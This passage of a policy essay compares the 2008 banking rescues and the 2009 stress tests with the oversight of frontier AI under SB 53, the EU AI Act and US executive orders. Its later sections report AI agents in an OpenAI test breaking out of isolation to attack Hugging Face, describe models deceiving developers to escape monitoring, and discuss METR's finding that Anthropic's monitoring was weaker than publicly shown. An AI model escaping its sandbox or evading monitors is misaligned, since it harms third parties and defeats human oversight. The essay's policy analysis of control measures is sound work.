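| FDIC proposal of 30 June | Not final; comments closed on 5 October |
| OCC proposal of 5 August | Not final; comments closed on 5 October |
| Joint statement of 16 July on highly sensitive data | Agencies are putting it into effect, but it is not a rule and nobody can enforce it in court |

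The July statement could also affect later investigations. Examiners may sometimes keep only a summary or a redacted copy in the supervisory record, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and Valukas relied heavily on documents from agency files. The effect should be small if the agencies apply the new approach only to technical security data, since investigators would have learned little from it about Lehman's cash or AIG's collateral. But the statement's list of sensitive categories is not exhaustive, and the banks are the first to suggest what belongs on it.

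## Supervisory findings made public, the 2009 stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

Since 2008, American regulators have twice published findings about individual banks that they normally keep secret, both times while the public was still nervous about banks. In May 2009 they released estimates of how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a deeper recession. In April 2023 the Fed released examination material on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology companies that had failed seven weeks earlier.

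### How the 2009 tests worked

By February 2009 the Treasury had put capital into most of the largest banks, but investors still doubted them. An economist at the New York Fed recalled on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), that investors did not know what some assets were worth, which banks held them, or how the government would treat a bank that was short of capital.

That month the Treasury announced stress tests for every American banking group with more than $100 billion of assets. The 19 groups held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the method:

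1. Supervisors gave the banks two paths for the economy. One followed the consensus of private forecasters, and the other was a deeper and longer recession.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 on both paths, guided by loss rates that supervisors supplied. For subprime mortgages, the suggested rates were 15 to 20 percent on the first path and 21 to 28 percent on the second. Five banks with large trading businesses also estimated their losses if the market shocks of late 2008 happened again.
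3. Supervisors compared the banks' estimates with one another and with their own models, and changed those they found too optimistic.
4. They calculated how much capital each bank would have at the end of 2010 after the deeper recession.

A bank passed if its common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, would still be at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. (A broader measure of capital had to reach 6 percent, but nearly all the shortfalls were in common equity.) Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $25 billion of common equity. In the deeper recession it loses $40 billion and earns $28 billion, so its equity falls to $13 billion. Ignoring taxes and dividends, it is $7 billion short of the $20 billion it needs.

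According to Bernanke's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), more than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the tests for ten weeks. In June 2008, the New York Fed had taken the investment banks' capital figures at face value. For the 2009 tests, examiners had loan records from 19 banks in the same format, so they could compare the banks' expected losses on the same kind of mortgage and see which were unusually low.

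In the 2009 stress tests, supervisors estimated that the 19 banks would lose $599 billion in the deeper recession scenario. Projected loan losses were 9.1 percent of loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. The economic scenario was less severe than that comparison suggests, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009, below the actual 9.3 percent.

### The shortfalls, bank by bank

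Nine of the 19 banks already had enough capital. The other ten had these shortfalls.

| Bank | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($bn) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
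| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 |

The total fell by $110 billion because banks had sold businesses, changed the form of their capital or earned more than expected. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the fall, largely through a plan to exchange preferred shares for common ones. The Treasury owned some of those preferred shares, so part of Citigroup's improvement came from public money that was already in the bank and would now absorb losses sooner.

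Bernanke stressed that the 2009 stress tests were not solvency tests, since all 19 banks exceeded the minimum capital requirements once he counted the Treasury's $216 billion in investments.

### Why publication did not start a run

The Fed acknowledged that it was departing from "the standard practice of keeping examination information confidential". It expected publication to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. Bernanke explained that investors expected large losses and were unusually uncertain about how large they would be. Publishing even a bad figure could therefore reassure investors who had feared a worse one.

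Publishing all 19 results together also kept strong banks from exposing weaker ones by announcing their own results first. The day before the release, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced what it would publish and at what time.

The Treasury also promised to buy convertible shares from any bank that could not fill its shortfall with private investment. Banks had 30 days to plan how to raise the money and six months to do it. A lender who read that Bank of America was $33.9 billion short therefore also knew that the Treasury would provide the capital if private investors did not. No similar promise accompanied an examiner's finding in the 1970s that Franklin National's liquidity was "hazardous."

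Four days after the release, Bernanke reported that all ten banks had pledged to meet the deadline and that several planned to issue debt without an FDIC guarantee. GMAC, a car lender, later needed more TARP money, but the others filled their shortfalls without new government capital. No bank used the Treasury's new programme. The promise may still have been necessary, because a guarantee that stops a run may never have to pay out.

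### Separating the information from the money

Bank shares had more than doubled from their March low before the stress test results came out, so publication cannot explain the whole recovery. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) looked for the effect of the information itself by measuring how far each bank's shares moved beyond what the wider market would predict. Investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares of banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse when the results came out.

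The examiners had therefore told investors something new. But the study cannot show how much the Treasury's promise mattered, because the promise covered all 19 banks and the Treasury had made it months earlier. Share prices are also an imperfect measure of calm, because a bank with a large shortfall had to issue many new shares, which hurt existing shareholders even if it made lenders safer.

*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* compares American and European tests between 2009 and 2019. It measures uncertainty by how much credit rating agencies disagree about the same bank, and finds less disagreement after the American results. Most of those tests had no special Treasury promise behind them, so the information apparently had some value by itself. But closer agreement among rating agencies in ordinary years does not show that test results can stop a panic. Heitz and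 Wheeler also note that share-price studies of American and European tests disagree about how much investors learned.

Europe came closer to publishing stress test results without enough money to cover the shortfalls. In July 2010 its supervisors reported that only seven of 91 banks were short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The European test was also too lenient, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the US Treasury's promise to provide capital. But a government that cannot pay for large shortfalls has a reason not to find them, and investors know this. The Treasury's promise probably made investors more likely to believe the examiners' figures, as well as less frightened by them.

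### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies with the same venture capital backers. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities and said it needed new capital. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday and that the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on Friday.

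SVB had about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, and depositors took out roughly a quarter of that amount in one day. By comparison, Wachovia lost 1.4 percent of its domestic deposits on the day that led officials to arrange its sale. SVB could have borrowed from the Fed against its bonds, but it had not prepared to do so on the scale it needed.

SVB reported the losses on its bonds in its public accounts, but outsiders could not see what its examiners thought of them.

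### The weekend decision

On Friday the FDIC said that insured depositors would have their money by Monday. Uninsured depositors would receive part of theirs within a week and might get more as the FDIC sold SVB's assets. Many companies needed those deposits to pay their staff. The FDIC looked for a buyer over the weekend but did not find one in time. On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which was also suffering a run.

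That evening the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury announced that every depositor at both banks would have full access to their money on Monday. The boards of the Fed and the FDIC had recommended the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it after consulting President Biden. Shareholders and some bondholders were not protected. The FDIC later estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks.

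The Fed also opened a lending programme for all banks under section 13(3). Banks could borrow for up to a year against Treasury and government-backed securities, which the Fed valued at face value. A bond with a face value of $100 could therefore support a $100 loan even if it would sell for $85. The Fed could pursue the borrower for any loss, and the Treasury put up $25 billion as further protection.

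The limits that Congress adopted in 2010 shaped these measures without preventing them:

- The FDIC could use the exception because regulators had already closed both banks.
- The Fed's programme was open to many banks and had the Treasury's approval, as the law now required.
- The FDIC could not guarantee deposits at every bank without a vote in Congress. Depositors at other regional banks had to guess whether officials would protect them too.

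The paperwork was also quicker. Yellen approved the exception before the announcement, whereas the formal approval for Citigroup came almost two months after that rescue was announced. GAO published its first review within seven weeks. But the decision resembled those of 2008. The leaders of three agencies made it over a weekend, using information that depositors and most of Congress did not have, and Congress did not vote.

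### What the Fed released seven weeks later

On 28 April 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, together with examination letters and ratings that it normally keeps secret. The review blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had done too little about the problems they did find.

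The documents showed that examiners were slow to act on their concerns. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how SVB planned for a shortage of cash, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022, and in November they told the bank to fix the model it used to measure the risk from rising interest rates. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

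The public waited much less time for this material than for the records of 2008.

| Record | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Examination material on SVB | April 2023 | 7 weeks after the failure |
| Valukas's report on Lehman | March 2010 | 18 months after the bankruptcy |
| Names of PDCF borrowers | December 2010 | Up to 33 months after the loans |
| Discount window loans in Bloomberg's request | March 2011 | About three years after the loans |

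SVB could no longer suffer a run when the Fed published its supervisory findings on the bank, but other regional banks were still in danger, and First Republic failed three days later. The Fed's decision to publish despite that danger weakens the case for keeping a failed bank's records secret for years.

But the Fed chose what to investigate, and according to the preface (Federal Reserve, 2023), its review covers events only up to 8 March and leaves out the closure. The release therefore shows what examiners knew about SVB but not how officials decided to protect its depositors. The record of the Lehman weekend took longer to come out but covers the decision in much more detail, because outside investigators could demand emails and question the participants.

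### Two reviews with different culprits

Barr's review also said that less assertive supervision and rule changes in 2019, which spared all but the largest banks from the strictest oversight, had let SVB's problems grow (KQED, 2023). The evidence for the effect of the rules was limited. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's concession that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank stronger. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (bankregblog, 2023) calls the conclusions about supervisors' attitudes the most interesting and also the most nebulous.

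In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, announced the first findings of a second review, conducted for the Fed by the consulting firm Starling (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It said examiners thought it safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it rejected the claim that the looser rules had caused the delay.

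In October Bowman returned to the subject in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that supervisors had issued 54 findings to SVB since 2019, but none had required it to reduce its core financial risks. This fits the documents from 2023, which show that examiners had told SVB to improve its plans and its interest rate model, but an accurate model would not have made its bonds safer.

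The two explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they felt pressure to produce more proof before criticising a bank, which would give an examiner good reason to fear being wrong. Bowman also cleared Randal Quarles, who had overseen the looser rules, partly because he gave up the supervision post in October 2021. His departure is weak evidence, since the rules and the habits they encouraged stayed in place.

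Both reviews came from officials with a stake in the findings. Barr wanted stricter rules, and Bowman wants supervisors to concentrate on serious financial risks and is cutting the Fed's supervision staff by about 30 percent. Observers already doubted in June that the second review would be neutral (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" (Liezel Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The Fed did not publish the full report with Bowman's first speech, and Warren then asked who had chosen the outside experts who saw it early (Law360, *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*).

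Examination teams must now send senior officials a monthly report on any problem where they were unsure whether to act. This could stop a concern from getting lost among junior staff. It would not have helped at Lehman, where senior officials knew about the cash shortfall and still did little.

### Stress tests that banks can predict

The 2009 tests became an annual exercise that helps determine how much capital large banks must hold. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's Board voted six to one on 30 September 2026 to change the tests. The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results when setting its capital requirement. 鲍 (2026) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published on a Chinese financial news site, that the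 Fed expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without changing their overall level much.

Banks had sued in 2024 for more openness, arguing that they could not plan their capital without seeing the stress test models. Publishing a model also lets outsiders find its mistakes. Barr, the only governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests.

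One objection is that banks can game a test they can predict. Suppose the Fed's model assumes that one kind of loan will lose 5 percent in a recession and another 10 percent, when both would really lose 8 percent. A bank that knows this can replace the second kind with the first and reduce its capital requirement without reducing its risk. If every bank does the same, they will all suffer together when the model proves wrong. Banks could hardly do this in 2009, because supervisors tested the assets they had held at the end of 2008, before the test was announced.

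SVB had joined the group of large banks too recently to face the Fed's test before it failed, but its case shows the danger of banks investing to suit the test. The Fed's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. A bank preparing for that would have had strong reason to buy long-term bonds, the investment that ruined SVB. Public comment might have exposed the gap, since anyone could have asked what would happen if rates rose, but it might also have revealed to banks which risks the Fed was not testing.

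Banks can game a stress test more easily if the Fed publishes the scenario and models before it sets the date for measuring their assets, because they then have time to rearrange those assets. Publishing results after a test gives them little to exploit. The drawback of averaging is that it delays changes in banks' requirements. If a bank's projected losses rise from 3 to 5 percent of its assets in a year, the Fed will set the bank's requirement as if they were 4 percent, and the rest of the increase will take effect a year later.

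Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses that banks must fix. Banks would have less reason to game the model, but the findings could become confidential supervisory information again, and outsiders would have to trust examiners to act on them.

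## 2008 as a model for AI emergencies

AI developers now give some governments confidential reports about the dangers of their models, much as banks open their files to examiners. Officials who read such a report might have to decide within days whether to stop a release, order a company to shut down a model or warn the public. As in 2008, they would rely on facts that few other people could see.

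### What AI developers must report

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before and then asked a group of experts for advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It sets these duties:

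1. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
2. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
3. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

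A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

Only staff with a specific need may read the reports on internal use. The Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, as bank examination reports are from FOIA. From January 2027 the Office must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary without company names. But SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own report, whereas a bank needs permission to reveal what its examiners found.

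The Office can do little about what it reads, because SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release or shut down a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety rules, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of it requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR (August 2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents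 had joined the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. California sued OpenAI on other claims four months later.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for a stronger law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to limit the use of AI to design its own successors and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the shutdown power as covering systems that officials "deem dangerous", which would leave the main judgement to them, as section 13(3) did. The Legislature would have to pass a law first, and Newsom leaves office in January.

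The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls this the main exception to a general lack of formal rules, and notes that a code of practice finalised in July 2025 puts these requirements into effect. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Before putting a model on the market, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on its risks. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

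Officials must keep this information confidential, but the Act gives them more power to use it than California's law does. The Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally, as Mehta points out, but California's quarterly summaries partly fill that gap.

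The federal government relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to assess frontier AI models. A 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The government cannot use the review to block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

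Officials finalised a testing framework in August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. Bank examiners kept their ratings of individual banks secret in 2008, but anyone could read the rules for assigning them. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

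Congress is considering several bills. One would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which could weaken or end California's reporting system. None of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September.

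| Arrangement | Status | Power of the officials who read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Pass reports on; the attorney general can sue |
| California's shutdown power | Recommended in November 2026, not law | Would order an immediate shutdown |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Modelled partly on California's approach |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement | Demand information, impose fines, restrict or withdraw a model |
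| Federal testing framework | Voluntary; finalised in August 2026 | No authority to block a release |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three state laws together. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Officials who regulate too early may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. That is a good reason to start with reports, but an emergency may come before officials have enough evidence to justify the power they need.

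### Two judgements based on unpublished evidence

In the week of 30 November 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption. The Record reported in December 2026 that they acted on unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*).

The same week, Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found about lattice cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers examined the main result and concluded that it did not break the American standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the officials' warning concerned separate discoveries. Outsiders could check Anthropic's results but had to trust the officials' warning.

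Publishing the discoveries could have shown attackers how to break encryption still in use. The warning was much less dangerous because an organisation that replaces weak encryption also protects the people it deals with, unlike a depositor who joins a bank run. Officials could therefore announce the threat and keep only the method secret.

If officials have overstated the threat, the harm is also modest, because organisations were already moving to new encryption and some will just have spent money earlier than they needed to. It is reasonable to follow such advice without seeing the evidence, but harder to justify a compulsory shutdown on the same basis. Publishing the evidence later would let outsiders judge the warning, although officials may have to wait years because attackers can store intercepted messages and decrypt them when they learn how.

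The other case concerns Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). METR (October 2026) assessed the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

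METR had also seen examples that were missing from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have been too confident in the company's safeguards, and could not have discovered this without METR.

METR was more open about its conclusion than bank supervisors were in 2008. The New York Fed lowered its rating of Citigroup that April but did not tell investors. But it had the legal power to examine Citigroup and could press it to raise capital. SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to see a developer's evidence, so their access depends on the company's consent. A company could respond to criticism by sharing less the next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be gentle and makes METR's severe criticism more credible.

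### What others have concluded from 2008

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, compares the financial crisis with the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic in a 2026 paper. It wants to know when a crisis leads governments to create lasting rules, and what that implies for AI. It thinks the response to 2008 succeeded because four conditions held:

- The crisis hurt all the major economies, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
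- Officials understood how financial trouble spread.
- Central banks, finance ministries and international forums already existed.
- Emergency powers let a few officials act quickly without the usual approvals.

In the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued over the facts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that governments should prepare for an AI crisis and proposes emergency powers that take effect when certain conditions are met. These powers would let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court oversight and strict transparency rules. Chatham House would also give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, a formal role in emergencies, because private companies hold most of the information about what those models can do.

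Its account of 2008 is too favourable where it describes the way financial trouble spread as "well understood". Fed officials understood bank runs in general, but Lehman's bankruptcy showed how little they knew about who owed what to whom.

Chatham House makes a better case for preparing institutions in advance, and the American rescues are more direct evidence for it than the comparison with COVID-19. The FDIC had the staff, the legal power and a practised method to sell Washington Mutual on the day it failed, whereas nobody had comparable power over Lehman. The same people made the decisions in both cases, in the same month, so preparation explains a good deal of the difference in outcome.

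In a July 2026 paper on preventing a crisis, Mehta argues that AI governance has two weaknesses that banking had before 2008. Discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing one model at a time can miss a danger building up across several companies. The New York Fed's June 2008 stress test of Lehman illustrates the first weakness, since staff found a $15 billion shortfall and little changed.

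To address it, Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse for reports about models that developers use internally. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. The clearinghouse would rank the reports and send each to a group of specialists, who would have instructions prepared in advance for cutting off a model's network access or withdrawing users' permissions. It would also look for patterns, such as the same method defeating safeguards at two companies. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, receive the reports and that a federal AI testing centre evaluate them. Neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

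Mehta would also adapt bank capital rules. Banks with riskier assets need more capital, and developers with riskier models would need more testing, tighter controls and more independent audits. The main measure is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.5, would score 9 × 10^25. If the developer confines it to an isolated test environment and reach falls to 0.01, the score falls by a factor of 50, to 1.8 × 10^24.

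The July attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of relying on that lower figure. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so they would have scored low for reach until they broke out. Mehta anticipates the problem by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models, but somebody would have to choose that minimum without knowing how likely an escape was.

The second measure counts hours of expert testing and gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1 and access through an ordinary public connection has a weight of 0.2. If a developer's own staff had an independence weight of 0.3, then 1,000 hours of their testing with full access would count as 300. The same number of hours from fully independent testers with public access would count as 200. A company could therefore make outside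 testing look less valuable by restricting access. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it.

Such measures can mislead, as Bear Stearns's comfortable risk-weighted capital ratio did in 2008. Mehta acknowledges that banks have manipulated risk weights, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to make this harder. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could make AI regulation look precise without the reliable data that makes them useful in banking. Mehta suggests pilot exercises to test whether the measures work, but the objection stands until someone runs them. The clearinghouse is the stronger half of the proposal, because officials could use a report of a security breach without converting it into a score.

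The oldest comparison is from 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled problems resembling the invention of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities). The inquiry found that the financial crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned". Sinick thought that officials had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters. Some risks were also not assigned to any particular agency, so each agency could assume that another would deal with them.

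Sinick based this on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI called the investigation shallow. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because financial crises recur, few of the people involved were risking their lives, and preventing the 2008 crisis mainly required national cooperation. Crises that officials prevent also leave much less of a record than those they fail to prevent, so choosing a famous failure will make policymakers look worse than they are on average.

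But later evidence supports Sinick's point about divided responsibility. Both the New York Fed and the SEC knew that Lehman's published cash figure was too high, and neither made the firm correct it. American officials could easily repeat this failure with AI, because a state office receives the mandatory reports while federal agencies run the voluntary tests.

### The comparison point by point

Chatham House considers what governments do after a crisis, while Mehta and MIRI focus mostly on the period before one. None of them examines in detail whether a few officials should make quick decisions based on secret evidence, as officials did in 2008. The table compares the conditions for such decisions in the United States.

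| | Financial rescues of 2008 | AI emergency in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Examiners inside the large banks for years; weaker supervision of Lehman and AIG | No federal supervisor with mandatory powers; a California office receives reports |
| Data | Examination files, cash figures and firms' own valuations | Companies' summaries, incident reports and tests that companies allow |
| Legal power | Section 13(3), the systemic risk exception and the FDIC's power to close banks | No dedicated power to stop a model |
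| Measure of harm | Dollars, though estimates differed by billions | No common measure |
| Reversibility | Borrowers could repay a loan, but nobody could undo a bankruptcy | A company can restart a model, but nobody can reliably recall a published or stolen one |
| Legislature | Passed a $700 billion law in two weeks, after one defeat | Considering bills on reporting and on overriding state laws |
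| Later record | Emails, minutes, audits and borrowers' names | Yearly totals in California; no equivalent federal duty to publish |

Whether the government should save an AI company that runs out of money is a separate question, which resembles 2008 directly.

The comparison with 2008 offers some support for acting quickly when the action can be reversed. Officials in 2008 could lend for a few days and reconsider, but they could not undo Lehman's bankruptcy. With AI, a short halt is usually easier to reverse than a release. If officials stop a release for a week and find no danger, the company loses a week, but once a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) are public, anyone may be able to copy it. Shutting down a model already in wide use could interrupt hospitals or payment systems that depend on it, so a halt is safest before release.

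Bear and AIG wanted the Fed's money, and AIG accepted harsh terms to get it. But an AI developer facing a shutdown order would usually prefer that officials did nothing, and would have reason to reveal as little as possible. This weakens the case for copying Judge's proposal that the Fed trade loans for information. The government could instead make disclosure a condition of something developers want, such as public contracts, but it would have to set that condition before the emergency.

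### Speed, secrecy and expertise

The need for speed is the clearest reason to use 2008 as a model. Bear Stearns's cash fell by $10 billion in a day, and hundreds of AI agents can act together faster than a legislature can meet. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is too long for such a case, and its 24-hour rule applies only when someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. An attack on computer systems might not qualify until it affected something like a hospital. Someone would need the authority to act before explaining the decision.

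Officials should not treat every AI danger as an emergency that must be resolved over a weekend. In 2008 the opening of Asian markets on Sunday evening, New York time, set a real deadline, whereas a developer that wants to release a model on Monday has chosen that date itself. Officials who can delay the release could use the time to consult more people and check the evidence, which officials in 2008 could rarely do.

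Secrecy is also easier to justify for some facts than for others. The California legislature exempted reports from public records requests because releasing them might threaten safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reasoning is convincing for an unrepaired security flaw or instructions for making a weapon, but much less so for the company's name, a model's failure on a test, or officials' reasons for acting.

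AI emergencies also differ from the 2008 rescues in when records can be safely published. Delayed publication suits bank records because the danger of a run passes. Software flaws can similarly be published after they are repaired, but instructions for a biological weapon may remain dangerous for decades. A single release date for a whole file would therefore be too early for the most dangerous pages or too late for the rest.

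Regulators should find it easier to request data from AI developers than it was to request it from Lehman, where the questions themselves could have frightened lenders. Asking a developer for test results does not usually make its model more dangerous, so regulators lose one of the best excuses for knowing too little when an emergency comes.

Judging AI risk also requires expertise that most legislators and judges lack. The same was true of mortgage securities, but the experts of 2008 disagreed and sometimes overlooked important dangers. Many also had ties to interested firms. For example, the New York Fed hired BlackRock while Merrill Lynch owned a large stake in it. Governments face the same problem with AI, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Officials need experts, but they should record what the experts said and who employed them. Officials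 left no written analysis of Lehman's collateral, so investigators later had little to examine.

### What the Fed had that AI officials lack

Section 13(3) let the Fed's Board approve the Bear loan within hours. No American law gives officials similarly direct power over an AI model. In an emergency, government lawyers would probably search for an old law to reinterpret, as the Treasury did to guarantee money market funds. The revoked 2023 order on AI did something similar when it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports from developers. Ordering a shutdown would be a much larger step than requiring reports.

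A developer could challenge such an order more easily than anyone could challenge the terms of AIG's rescue. AIG had accepted its loan, but an unwilling developer would have an obvious injury and a strong reason to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit would provide a check that was largely missing in 2008, but an official who expected to lose in court might hesitate even when a model was dangerous.

Creating the power in advance also has risks. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on developers or to punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Proposed protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review and an expiry date unless legislators renew the system. These would reduce the danger but slow officials down somewhat. The systemic risk exception had a simpler protection, which was that the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury all had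 to agree. Officials still managed to use it for Wachovia over a weekend.

A new law would also have to specify when the power applies. Chatham House's fixed conditions would prevent officials from declaring an emergency whenever they liked, but fixed conditions can miss unforeseen events. SB 53 defined serious incidents carefully, yet its definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face ten months later. A broader condition would cover more unforeseen events but leave more to officials' judgement. One compromise would let officials act on a broad condition for a few days and require a court or legislature to approve anything longer.

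Even with a legal power, officials would have no equivalent of the collateral test. That test was vague, but Ball could compare the loan Lehman needed with the collateral it had. There is no similar figure for judging a model's danger. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion describe how bad an outcome would be, but officials would still have to estimate how likely it was.

METR's and Anthropic's assessments show how hard that estimate is. The two organizations agreed that the risk from misalignment was low but weighed the evidence differently. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough harm, it may rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. Assessors who agree about the current model could therefore disagree about the next one.

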